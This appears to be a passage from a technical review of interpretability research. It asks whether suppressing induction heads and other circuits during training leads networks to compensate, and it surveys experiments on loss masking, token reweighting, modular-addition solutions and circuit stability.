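Şahin and colleagues call their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, the linguists' term for words that occur only once in a text. It excludes a token from the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of excluded positions. In the sentence "the cat saw the dog and the cat ran", with each word as one token, the rule excludes the second "cat" because "the cat" has occurred before. Every other word counts, including the third "the", since "and the" is a new pair.

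The method also penalizes copying, as the last word of the sentence shows. After the second "cat", an induction head would promote "saw", which followed "cat" the first time. The right word is "ran", and this prediction counts toward the loss. Throughout the training text, wherever an induction head would be right, the pair is a repeat and the rule excludes it, so exact copying is always wrong at the positions that remain.

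Training still rewards looser kinds of copying. In "Maria left early, so they phoned Maria", the second "Maria" still counts toward the training loss because "phoned Maria" is a new pair, and a model can predict the name better by using its earlier mention. Repeated tokens are common. *Copy-Paste Language Models* reports that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, have already occurred within the same 4,000-token context.

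Şahin and colleagues trained two models with one billion parameters each for 19,900 steps from the same initial weights. The ordinary model learned from every token, while the masked model learned only from tokens outside $\mathcal{M}$.

### How far copying fell

Şahin and colleagues tested copying on 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens, each followed by a repetition. At the end of training, the masked model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, most of them in a burst early in training. In the masked model, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps.

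Even the heads that attended to the right place often didn't copy. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and replaced each head's output with its average on ordinary text. Six of the ten heads in the masked model had been lowering the probability of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model. This makes sense if copying increases the loss, because a head that finds the token that came next last time can help by lowering that token's probability.

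Excluding almost a third of the tokens might have weakened copying just by giving the model less to learn from. To check, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of exclusions in each context, but at random positions. After 5,000 steps, it copied random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the masked model. The choice of tokens therefore caused the difference, at least during the 5,000 steps that the random-masking run lasted.

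The masked model seems to have improved at copying later. If the ordinary model's accuracy stayed near 94%, an accuracy 66% lower would be about 32%, more than twice the masked model's accuracy at step 5,000.

A model can learn some copying even when training discourages it. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads form anyway, because knowing the preceding token has other uses, such as assembling words from fragments. Later heads may then match tokens almost by accident. To test this, they took the output of an early layer in the partly trained ordinary model, which contained previous-token information, and inserted it into the untrained version of the same network. The highest prefix-matching score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded included two of the three that ended up with the highest scores in the masked model. The random initial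 weights had apparently given these heads a slight tendency to match tokens, which training did not fully remove.

### Tasks whose answers are not in the prompt

The masked model did worse than the ordinary model on extractive tasks, as expected. Its accuracy at choosing the first of three words was 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. Among the extractive tasks with a statistically significant difference, it did better on only one, picking out the abstract concept from a list of five words.

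The researchers then gave both models 34 abstractive tasks, with five examples in each prompt. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Masked | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | Masked, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling rules, such as capitalizing (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings, such as plurals (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
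| Facts, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The last two columns are included because some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. One task is to name the instrument a musician plays, and it has four possible answers. The ordinary model got 23.9% right, about the same as guessing. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples that never contained the right answer, it got 0.0% right. It had probably been repeating answers from the prompt regardless of which one was correct.

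Keeping the answer out of the examples removes this advantage but creates another. Every answer in the prompt is then wrong, so a model that avoids repeating those answers will do better even if it can't do the task, and the masked model has learned to avoid repetition. When the task is to classify a text as positive or negative, for example, all five examples show the wrong label. On this task, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the masked model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%.

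The masked model did better on translation and on the tasks on word forms and meanings. These tasks give the fairest comparison because keeping the answer out made almost no difference to them. The ordinary model may have done worse partly because it copies too readily. GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers used as a judge, rated 84% of that model's continuations of ordinary text as not fluent, and the examples the researchers examined soon became repetitive.

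In both models, accuracy on most tasks rose as the number of examples increased from one to five, so the models were learning something from the prompt and not just recalling facts. But overall accuracy was only around 20%, and it was close to 1% on some tasks, such as translation from Indonesian. The results concern the beginnings of abstractive in-context learning and may not apply to the more complex forms found in larger models.

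#### What the usual measure of in-context learning recorded

The timing argument for induction heads relied on how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the ordinary model, this gap grew suddenly when the induction heads formed. In the masked model, it shrank during training, which would suggest that in-context learning was getting worse. Yet when the answer was kept out of the examples, both models began to solve abstractive tasks at about the same point in training.

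Şahin and colleagues recomputed the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither token. The sudden rise in the ordinary model disappeared and the two models no longer differed significantly, so the original measure had mostly recorded copying.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had already found that, in small models, ablating most of the other heads seemed to increase in-context learning by this measure. The paper attributes this to tokens that can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. When ablation damages the model's ability to use general knowledge, the context has more to contribute, so the measured gain rises even though the model gets worse.

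### Stricter masking, more seeds and a larger model

A model might still learn copying from near-repeats. For example, "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, but the network represents them similarly. In a stricter version of the experiment, Şahin and colleagues therefore excluded a position from the loss if both tokens of the pair were sufficiently similar to those of an earlier pair. This excluded 52.5% of all tokens, instead of 31.7%, and made copying accuracy 89% lower than the ordinary model's.

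Abstractive accuracy also fell, from 20.6% to 10.9%. With the answer kept out of the examples, it fell less, from 15.1% to 12.8%. The losses varied by task. The stricter model scored 18.3% on word forms and meanings, against 30.3% for the ordinary model, but it named capitals about as well (29.1% against 29.6%) and was better at translation (7.9% against 4.3%).

Abstractive tasks may need a small amount of copying, which the milder masking had left in place. Alternatively, the stricter rule may have removed too many useful training examples of other kinds. The researchers favour the second explanation, and the results for capitals and translation show that some abstractive abilities can develop with very little copying. Training a model with 52.5% of its tokens excluded at random would help to settle the question for the other abilities, but the random-masking control matched only the share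 of tokens excluded by the milder rule.

The main results come from one random seed for each type of model. Şahin and colleagues repeated the comparison with two more seeds, using different hardware and a different numerical format. Eight and nine heads had prefix-matching scores above 0.8 in the two ordinary models, compared with one and two in the two masked models. When the examples did not contain the answer, all four models stayed below 3% on abstractive tasks until step 3,000, then improved at similar rates.

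They also trained two models with 2.8 billion parameters each. The masked model again copied much less, and scored 25.2% on the abstractive tasks, compared with 23.0% for the ordinary model. The gap was wider with the answer kept out, at 30.3% to 18.4%. The larger masked model did better at both translation and word forms, so the advantage doesn't depend entirely on how the examples were chosen.

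### Compensation or independence?

The masked models still learned from many tokens that reward abstractive abilities, and they developed these abilities with few induction heads. They may have compensated by learning a different mechanism. Or ordinary models may never have used induction heads for these tasks, in which case the masked models had nothing to compensate for.

The best evidence for independence from copying comes from function-vector heads, which are attention heads whose output carries information about the task that the examples demonstrate, such as "name the capital". To find them, researchers record a head's average output on prompts for one task and insert it into a prompt whose examples are paired with the wrong answers. If the right answer becomes more likely, the head must be supplying information about the task. The head does not need to attend to the answer, so it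 can help even when the answer is not in the prompt.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in trained models and found that function-vector heads matter more for in-context learning. Function-vector heads sit slightly deeper in the network, and few heads rank among the strongest of both kinds, but function-vector heads tend to have higher induction scores than most other heads. Yin and Steinhardt also found signs that some heads start out as induction heads and later take on other roles in in-context learning.

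Şahin and colleagues found that the masked model still developed function-vector heads, which suggests that these heads don't have to begin as strong induction heads. Ablating them harmed abstractive tasks more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of whole words, also formed, with scores similar to those in the ordinary model. This bears on a question left open by Feucht and colleagues, who had seen some concept heads score highly as token-copying heads earlier in training. Many concept heads may start this way, but a model evidently doesn't need many strong token-copying heads to develop them. A brief or weak phase of token matching could still contribute, since the masking didn't eliminate it.

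An ablation of previous-token heads suggests that the masked models compensated. Disabling the two strongest heads reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to almost zero. The masked model lost less accuracy, and the model with stricter masking lost the least. Şahin and colleagues conclude that masking led to more distributed strategies, whereas the ordinary model relied on a few heads.

This result is harder to interpret than the survival of the function-vector heads. The masked model may process its examples in a way that depends less on adjacent tokens. Or it may have spread the previous-token function across more heads, so that enough remain after two are removed. Ablating all the previous-token heads together would help distinguish these possibilities. The damage in the ordinary model might also be quite general, since a network without information about the previous token will have trouble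 combining tokens into words.

The two findings are compatible. Abstractive tasks seem largely independent of strong induction heads, but the earlier processing that both copying and abstractive tasks can use may have changed when training stopped rewarding copying. If so, the masked model compensated by changing how it gathers information from the prompt, although it still uses the same kind of heads to identify the task.

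### Reweighting tokens in a smaller model

In *Patterning*, published in January 2026, Wang and Murfet also altered the reward for copying, but they gave each token its own weight in the loss instead of following a fixed rule about repeated pairs. Their transformer had three million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs.

To choose the weights, they needed to know which tokens promote induction heads. They started with a finished ordinary model and estimated how each of its 16 heads would respond if a given token became slightly more common in the training data. This gave 16 numbers per token. They then combined these into one score $z$, which is strongly negative for tokens that complete a repeated phrase. To suppress the circuit, they set the weight of each token to

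$$w(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z \le -2 \\ 1 + z/2 & -2 < z < 0 \\ 1 & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

A token with a score of −3 has no influence on training, one with a score of −0.5 has 75% of its normal influence, and one with a positive score keeps its full influence. In other runs, Wang and Murfet gave the most negative tokens two or four times their normal weight. For each setting, they trained four models for about 20,000 steps, well past the point where the circuit normally appears.

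With a weight of zero, almost no induction heads formed, and previous-token heads were weaker. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with the fourfold weight often had three, which formed sooner. Wang and Murfet say that suppression delayed or prevented the circuit, but determining which would require training beyond 20,000 steps.

They did not report how accurately the suppressed models copy. The indirect evidence is the loss on ordinary text, which they plotted for one model per setting. The suppressed model had the highest loss, and its curve separated from the ordinary model's at about the time induction heads would normally form. Because text often repeats phrases, losing the ability to copy would produce this pattern. But the penalized models of Şahin and colleagues could still copy despite low prefix-matching scores, so the low scores alone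 don't show that the suppressed models can't. Testing them on repeated random tokens would show whether they can.

An undetected copying route is less likely here because training no longer rewarded one. But it is unclear how selective the intervention was, since the network's responses to numbers, word endings and opening brackets also changed. Like Honarvar's method, this one requires fully training an ordinary model first, and calculating the scores took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

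The previous-token heads were weaker here, unlike in the experiment with billion-parameter models. Şahin and colleagues argue that such heads have other uses, but a two-layer model without MLPs may have fewer of those uses. Alternatively, the scores may have removed some of the tokens that encourage previous-token heads for other reasons.

### Induction heads that do little of the work

If removing the reward for copying reduces the number of induction heads, increasing that reward should produce more of them. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether a model with more induction activity is better at in-context learning. They inserted snippets into the training text, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, a snippet preceded about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the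 end. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, using the same number of training steps for all models of the same size.

In the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear in earlier layers and slightly increased their number. But they didn't reliably improve in-context learning. Averages on standard benchmarks hardly changed. On a set of 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalizing a word or choosing one from a list, the billion-parameter model trained only on natural text did best.

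Sabry and Belz then ablated the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table gives the change in average accuracy on the 19 tasks, relative to the same model without ablation.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads | Natural text: random heads | With copying snippets: induction heads | With copying snippets: random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
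| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

The models trained on natural text lost more performance without their strongest induction heads. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models rely on a few heads, while training on the snippets creates heads that can substitute for one another. On this view, a training method can make a structure more visible without making the model depend on it.

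The differences are less consistent than this suggests. Ablating random heads raised accuracy by 17% in the smallest model, so the measurements are noisy. Subtracting the effect of random ablation in the models with 0.5 billion parameters reverses the order, and the loss is then larger with snippets (14.1 percentage points) than with natural text (10.4). At one billion parameters, the natural-text model also had more heads with a positive copying score than the best-performing snippet model, 12 compared with 6. The snippets therefore didn't increase induction activity at every size, although the paper makes the general claim that they do.

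A small loss after ablation could also mean either that the model has spare induction heads, as Sabry and Belz believe, or that it barely uses induction heads for these tasks. Ablating progressively more of them would help distinguish these explanations, because the model should eventually fail at the tasks only if it relies on those heads. The snippets also replaced some natural text, which could explain part of the difference in performance.

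Some snippets repeated the 20 tokens in reverse order, which should have encouraged heads that copy backwards. The scores for such heads stayed near zero in every model, with a maximum of about 0.04. Rewarding a behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee that the expected structure will form. The models may have predicted the reversed tokens in some other way, or not learned to predict them at all.

### A built-in substitute

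The models in *Copy-Paste Language Models* have few induction heads for a different reason. Copying is as useful to them as to any other language model, but Godey and Artzi added a module that makes it easy. The module looks at the final state of the residual stream at each position, compares the current position with all earlier ones, and gives each a share of its attention. It then adds up the shares of all positions that hold the same token, which yields a probability for that token. The model combines this with its usual prediction:

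$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{usual}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

Here $v$ is a possible next token and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes at each position. If the usual prediction gives "B" a probability of 0.1, the copying module gives it 0.9, and $\lambda$ is 0.8, the combined probability is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74. The model learns when to copy by minimizing the ordinary prediction loss, with no separate reward for using the module.

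The models with the module had fewer induction heads than ordinary models (4 against 13 to 15), but they were better at copying random sequences. With full attention, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, while the ordinary model got worse as the distance between the repetitions grew. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model's loss was 13.8, higher than the 10.8 it would have had by assigning every token equal probability.

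A model with few induction heads can thus copy well or badly. Training gave the masked model of Şahin and colleagues little reward for copying, and it copied badly. Training rewarded copying just as much in the copy-paste models as in ordinary ones, but the module did most of the copying. The module does nearly the same job as an induction head, and it too relies on each position holding information about the previous token. It isn't counted as an induction head because it isn't one of the network's ordinary attention heads.

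This resembles relocation, since a similar structure does the same work in another place. But nobody prevented the ordinary heads from forming, and the designers supplied most of the alternative, so the network didn't have to discover it. The result is therefore little evidence of how often networks compensate without such help, though it does support the idea that a structure develops less when something else already does its job.

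Godey and Artzi also tested whether the module's benefits come only from copying at the output. They blocked the training signal that passes from the module back into the rest of the network, and most of the benefits disappeared. The module had evidently changed what the other layers learned, as well as adding a way to copy. Switching the module off in a trained model would show how much the four remaining induction heads can copy.

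## Why other routes exist and which one training takes

Godey and Artzi built a second way of copying into their models. In most of the other experiments, the alternative developed during training, so the architecture must have allowed more than one solution from the start. Some alternatives exist because the attention heads in a layer are interchangeable. They all have the same form and the network adds their outputs, so swapping the weights of two heads doesn't change what it computes. A structure that can form in one head can therefore form in any other head in the layer, and relocation is possible in principle whenever an intervention leaves some of those heads free.

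The other two forms of compensation, re-implementation and a different algorithm, require another kind of solution. Such solutions can arise without any suppression.

### Two ways to add on a clock

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies small transformers trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around, as when 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. The networks worked with 59 numbers instead of 12, and the researchers found two main solutions, which they call Clock and Pizza.

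Both solutions place the numbers around a circle. On an ordinary clock, each number is 30° further round than the last, so 3 is at 90° and 10 is at 300°. The Clock solution adds the two angles to get 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. Adding the angles requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which the attention mechanism can do.

The Pizza solution takes the midpoint between the two points. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies in the direction 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives the position of 1. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line. That takes averages and absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily.

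The weakness of this method is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different sums but the same midpoint. This shows in the logits for a possible answer $c$:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here $w$ is the angle corresponding to adding 1. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.97 for 6 and 7 but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so that a pair on opposite sides of one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain differences between $a$ and $b$.

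They used two measurements to tell the solutions apart:

| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity: how similarly small changes to the two inputs affect a logit | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance: how much the right answer's logit still varies when $a-b$ is fixed, relative to its overall variation | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The Pizza network had constant attention: its heads attended equally to all positions and could not learn to do otherwise. The Clock network had ordinary, learned attention. Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that mixed the two. Pizza dominated when attention was mostly constant, and Clock when it was mostly learned. In wider networks, the switch from Pizza to Clock happened at a higher proportion of learned attention, perhaps because extra width benefits the linear layers more than attention.

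Holding attention constant is a form of suppression during training, although the researchers don't describe it that way. It removes a mechanism the network could have used for multiplication, while training still rewards correct sums. The networks nevertheless reached 100% accuracy on sums withheld from training. In this report's terms, this would be re-implementation, since Clock and Pizza give the same answers.

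There may be many more solutions. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clear circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of those networks for later work.

### How different are the two solutions?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes that Clock and Pizza are separate algorithms. It treats them as two versions of one general method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer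 fits all the sets well. The sets are approximate because a prime number such as 59 can't be divided into equal groups.

McCracken and colleagues accept that the detailed circuits may still differ greatly. They compare this to two programmers writing the same search algorithm with different data structures.

In their account, one method also contains many routes. With 59 numbers, a network can use any of 29 frequencies, each of which orders the numbers differently around a circle. Networks of the kind Zhong and colleagues studied typically use between three and seven. There are 118,755 ways to choose five frequencies out of 29, so preventing a network from using one of them would leave plenty of alternatives. However, training doesn't always produce all frequencies equally often. With 66 numbers, which unlike 59 can be divided into equal groups, networks more often used the frequencies that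 match those groups.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock solution does not occur naturally. They grouped all neurons with the same frequency and looked at the shape formed by the inputs to each group, rather than examining neurons individually. The shape was a disc, as the Pizza solution predicts, in networks with constant attention and in networks with learned attention, including a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published.

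But their appendix contains evidence that the two kinds of network still differ. They compared the networks using a statistical distance that is close to zero for identical distributions. The distance was below 0.04 for the inputs that activate neurons most strongly, but 0.77 for gradient symmetricity, which they classify as a very strong difference. They also found that some neurons in the networks with learned attention respond directly to the sum, as the Clock solution would require. Learned attention therefore seems to do some multiplication, but much less than the original account implied.

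A network can only compensate for the loss of a mechanism that it would otherwise have used. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are mostly right, the networks would have relied mainly on the Pizza solution even if attention had been free to vary, so holding it constant was less of a test of compensation than it seemed.

### The same algorithm in different heads

Attention heads can also exchange roles while the algorithm stays the same. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) took the names task studied in GPT-2 and tracked how several Pythia models performed it during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost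 this role towards the end of training, just as a head in a later layer was taking it up. Performance remained stable.

The researchers measured how much each step of the circuit contributed at successive checkpoints to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. They identified the heads for each step afresh at every checkpoint, so a step could keep its importance even if different heads performed it. The heads that directly promote the right name or suppress the wrong one accounted for more than 70% of the effect measured at that step, and the contributions of the earlier steps were generally above 50%. None of these figures changed dramatically when heads changed roles.

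This resembles relocation, except that nobody had suppressed anything. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance stable, but they did not test this. They analysed the algorithm's stability only for the names task and caution that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of solutions.

They also started measuring only after all parts of the circuit had appeared. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the earlier period and found that the models went through a stage of preferring the wrong name. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, although its general predictions were improving. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses that name gave less than 1% of its attention to the name's second occurrence.

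Dahiya and Blondin then copied the suppressing head's final weights into the early model. In three models of different sizes, this produced between 35% and 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring. The finished circuit therefore does not fully show what an intervention early in training would act on. For example, blocking the copying heads at step 2,000 would remove heads that were harming performance at the time, whatever they might do later.

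### Two rules that fit the same data

Networks can also learn different rules that all solve the same training task but disagree on other inputs, as with the hypothetical bracket-counting network described earlier. *Patterning* reports a real experiment of this kind, using a task from previous work by Li and colleagues.

Transformers learned to classify sequences of brackets as correct or incorrect. The training data contained no sequences like ")(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly. Nested accepts a sequence only if every bracket is properly matched, while Equal-Count accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets. Wang and Murfet found out which rule a network had learned by testing it on the withheld sequences, which Nested rejects and Equal-Count accepts.

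They then tried to change the outcome by adding sequences to the training data. They had estimated how each training sequence affects the complexity of the two solutions, meaning how precisely the network's weights must be set to implement them. To make Nested more complex, one modified set added sequences that are almost nested, such as "(())))", which would be correct without the last two brackets. To make Equal-Count more complex, the other set added sequences with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so adding them doesn't make either rule more accurate than the other.

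Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each set:

| Training data | Average accuracy on withheld sequences | Approximate share learning Nested | Approximate share learning Equal-Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 31% | 69% |
| With extra almost-nested sequences | 0.004 | 0% | 100% |
| With extra almost-equal sequences | 0.497 | 50% | 50% |

The shares in the first and third rows are estimated from average accuracy, which equals the share of networks that learned Nested if every network follows one of the rules perfectly. For the second row, Wang and Murfet report that all 100 networks learned Equal-Count.

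The almost-nested sequences worked as intended, raising the complexity of Nested and leaving that of Equal-Count nearly unchanged. The almost-equal sequences shifted training towards Nested, but for an unexpected reason. They reduced the complexity of both solutions, but reduced that of Nested more. This result supports the idea that relative complexity influences which rule a network learns, but it also shows that the method can't yet reliably predict how changing the data will affect complexity.

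### Weighing loss against complexity

The theory behind the experiment is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible settings of a network's weights and updates it using the training data. A solution such as Nested corresponds to a region of weight settings, and the theory gives the probability of each region after the update. For two solutions A and B, to leading order,

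$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A)\log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is a solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its complexity, called the local learning coefficient. This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the penalty strength $\lambda$ in earlier sections. Consider the region of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by no more than some small amount. Halving that amount shrinks the region by a factor of about $2^{\lambda}$, so with $\lambda = 3$ it shrinks to about an eighth of its size. A solution with a low $\lambda$ has more nearby weight settings with almost the same loss, which makes it more probable than a solution with equal loss and a higher $\lambda$.

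Suppose that A has the lower loss, with $L_B - L_A = 0.001$, but B is simpler, with $\lambda_B - \lambda_A = -2$:

| Training examples | Loss term | Complexity term | Log odds of A over B | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +10.0 | −18.4 | −8.4 | B |
| 100,000 | +100.0 | −23.0 | +77.0 | A |

The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of that number. A small advantage in loss therefore eventually outweighs a disadvantage in complexity, in this case at about 20,000 examples.

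The formula also suggests what a penalty on a structure might do, although this is an inference and not a result from *Patterning*. If solution A uses the penalized structure, the penalty adds $c$ to its loss, and the first term becomes $n(L_B - L_A - c)$. With 100,000 examples, a penalty of $c = 0.001$ cancels A's advantage in loss and leaves only the complexity term of −23.0, which favours B. Any penalty above about 0.0008 would also favour B, assuming that it leaves the complexities unchanged.

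Now suppose a third solution, C, avoids the penalized structure, is as complex as A, and has a loss only 0.0001 higher than A's. Its log odds over B are 90 − 23, or 67, so C is far more probable than B. The copying models that attended one position further on may have learned a solution like this. Penalizing one pattern is therefore likely to favour its nearest unpenalized equivalent, if there is one.

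These calculations predict the outcome of training only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that are probable under the Bayesian theory. The Bayesian calculation compares all possible weight settings, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Wang and Murfet describe the link between the two as a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, and consider their own results further evidence for it.

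The mixed outcome on the original bracket data gives some reason for caution. Both rules fit those data perfectly, so only the complexity term matters. With 10,000 examples, a difference in complexity of 1 would favour the simpler rule by 10,000 to 1. The networks instead split roughly 69 to 31, which would require a difference of less than 0.1 if the smaller terms in the theory are negligible. The random starting weights may also lead each network to one rule or the other, and the network may then stay there.

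### Which route comes first

Gradient descent changes a network step by step, so the solution the network reaches first affects what it learns later. Simplicity bias leads it to learn simple patterns first, and those patterns can remove the error that would have driven it to learn a better solution.

In 2021, Pezeshki and colleagues described this effect in *Gradient Starvation*. Suppose a network learns to recognize boats in photographs where boats always appear on water. It could use the water or the shape of the hull. Let $m$ be the network's margin on an image, meaning how far its output favours the right answer. With the usual loss for a choice between two classes, the gradient for every feature in that image contains the factor

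$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start, $m$ is 0 and the factor is 0.5. If the network learns to use water first and this raises $m$ to 4, the factor falls to 0.018. The gradient for learning about hulls is then about 28 times weaker, although the hull is as informative as before. If the water feature had been suppressed, $m$ would have stayed near 0, and the network could have learned about hulls without this slowdown. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalizing large outputs, so that the network can't become so confident from one feature that it stops learning others.

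Gradient starvation is one reason to expect compensation. An ordinary network may lack an alternative mechanism only because it learned the usual one first. This would fit the attention heads that seem to compete to reduce the loss first. It could also help explain why BERT developed its alternative strategy early when researchers penalized attention to syntax. But starvation requires that both mechanisms help with the same examples, so suppressing one does not strengthen the gradient for an alternative that would be useful only on other inputs.

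Suppression can also hinder an alternative. *Strategy Coopetition* (Singh et al., 2025) studied small transformers in which in-context learning appeared and later faded. A second strategy gradually replaced it. In this strategy, the network recalls a label stored in its weights but also depends on that label being present in the context. The two strategies competed but shared parts of their circuits. In-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own, and appeared when it did because the second strategy was slowly developing at the same time. The researchers call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

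In such a network, suppressing the second strategy from the start might allow in-context learning to last longer if the intervention blocks a part that only the second strategy uses, but it could delay or prevent in-context learning if it blocks a part that both use. Competition between two mechanisms in a finished network is therefore not enough to predict that suppressing one during training will help the other.

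### When compensation is likely

This evidence suggests four conditions that make compensation likely. They are inferences from theory and from results on mostly small networks, and no experiment has yet tested all four together.

The parts of the network that the intervention leaves free need enough spare capacity to hold another solution. The retrained transformers with a single active head had enough, because one head was sufficient for the task. Whether extra capacity helps also depends on the kind of component. Extra attention heads would not help a network whose attention is held constant, but a wider MLP might.

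Training must also continue to reward the capability. Suppose A is a network with the capability and B is a simpler network without it. If the capability no longer lowers the loss, the first term of the formula is zero and the complexity term favours B. A network may then fail to learn the capability even though it has plenty of room for it.

Training can reach an alternative mechanism only through small changes to the weights, each of which lowers the loss or at least does not raise it much. It may never find an excellent solution that the architecture allows, either because an established strategy has left little error to learn from or because the intervention has blocked a part that the alternative shares with the usual mechanism.

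Finally, training has to run for enough steps and on enough data. More steps give the network time to get through a plateau, while more data can favor a better solution even if it is more complex. Repeating a small dataset many times provides only the extra steps.

Researchers could test capacity and reachability separately by applying the same penalty to networks of several sizes and starting some of them from weights where an alternative had already partly formed. If only the larger networks compensated, the smaller ones probably lacked the capacity. If networks of every size compensated, but only with this head start, they all had the capacity for an alternative that training could not reach from the usual starting weights.

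## What "capability lost" and "capability kept" establish

Tests of capacity and reachability would help explain why a suppressed network succeeded or failed. Most researchers have only established whether it did. Each outcome has at least four explanations, and earlier experiments provide a result that fits each one:

| Outcome | Explanation | A result that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The capability never depended on the structure | Function-vector heads still formed, and still mattered for abstractive tasks, when Şahin and colleagues removed the reward for copying |
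| Kept | The measure of the structure fell, but the computation survived | The penalized copying models attended one position later |
| Kept | The structure moved to other components | Each head in Singh and colleagues' network could learn the task alone |
| Kept | A different algorithm took over | The suppressed BERT of Chen and colleagues almost caught up on GLUE, apparently by using the broader content of a passage |
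| Lost | No available route works without the structure | One-layer transformers, which can't hold the usual induction circuit, never show the sudden improvement in in-context learning |
| Lost | Another route exists, but training did not reach it in time or could no longer reach it | Honarvar's networks were still improving when he stopped, and BERT models released late did not form the syntactic structure |
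| Lost | The intervention did other damage | Resetting the optimizer state along with the heads stalled training |
| Lost | The capability test measured the structure itself | The gap between the 50th and 500th tokens shrank in a model that was learning abstractive tasks |

Researchers usually want to know whether a capability depends on the structure in an ordinary network. "Kept" is evidence against that dependence only if the capability never needed the structure. Under the other three explanations, an ordinary network could rely on the structure completely. "Lost" is misleading if the intervention did other damage or the test measured the wrong thing. Several explanations can be true at once. For example, BERT may have got worse at grammar both because it lacked syntactic structure and because it lost local context.

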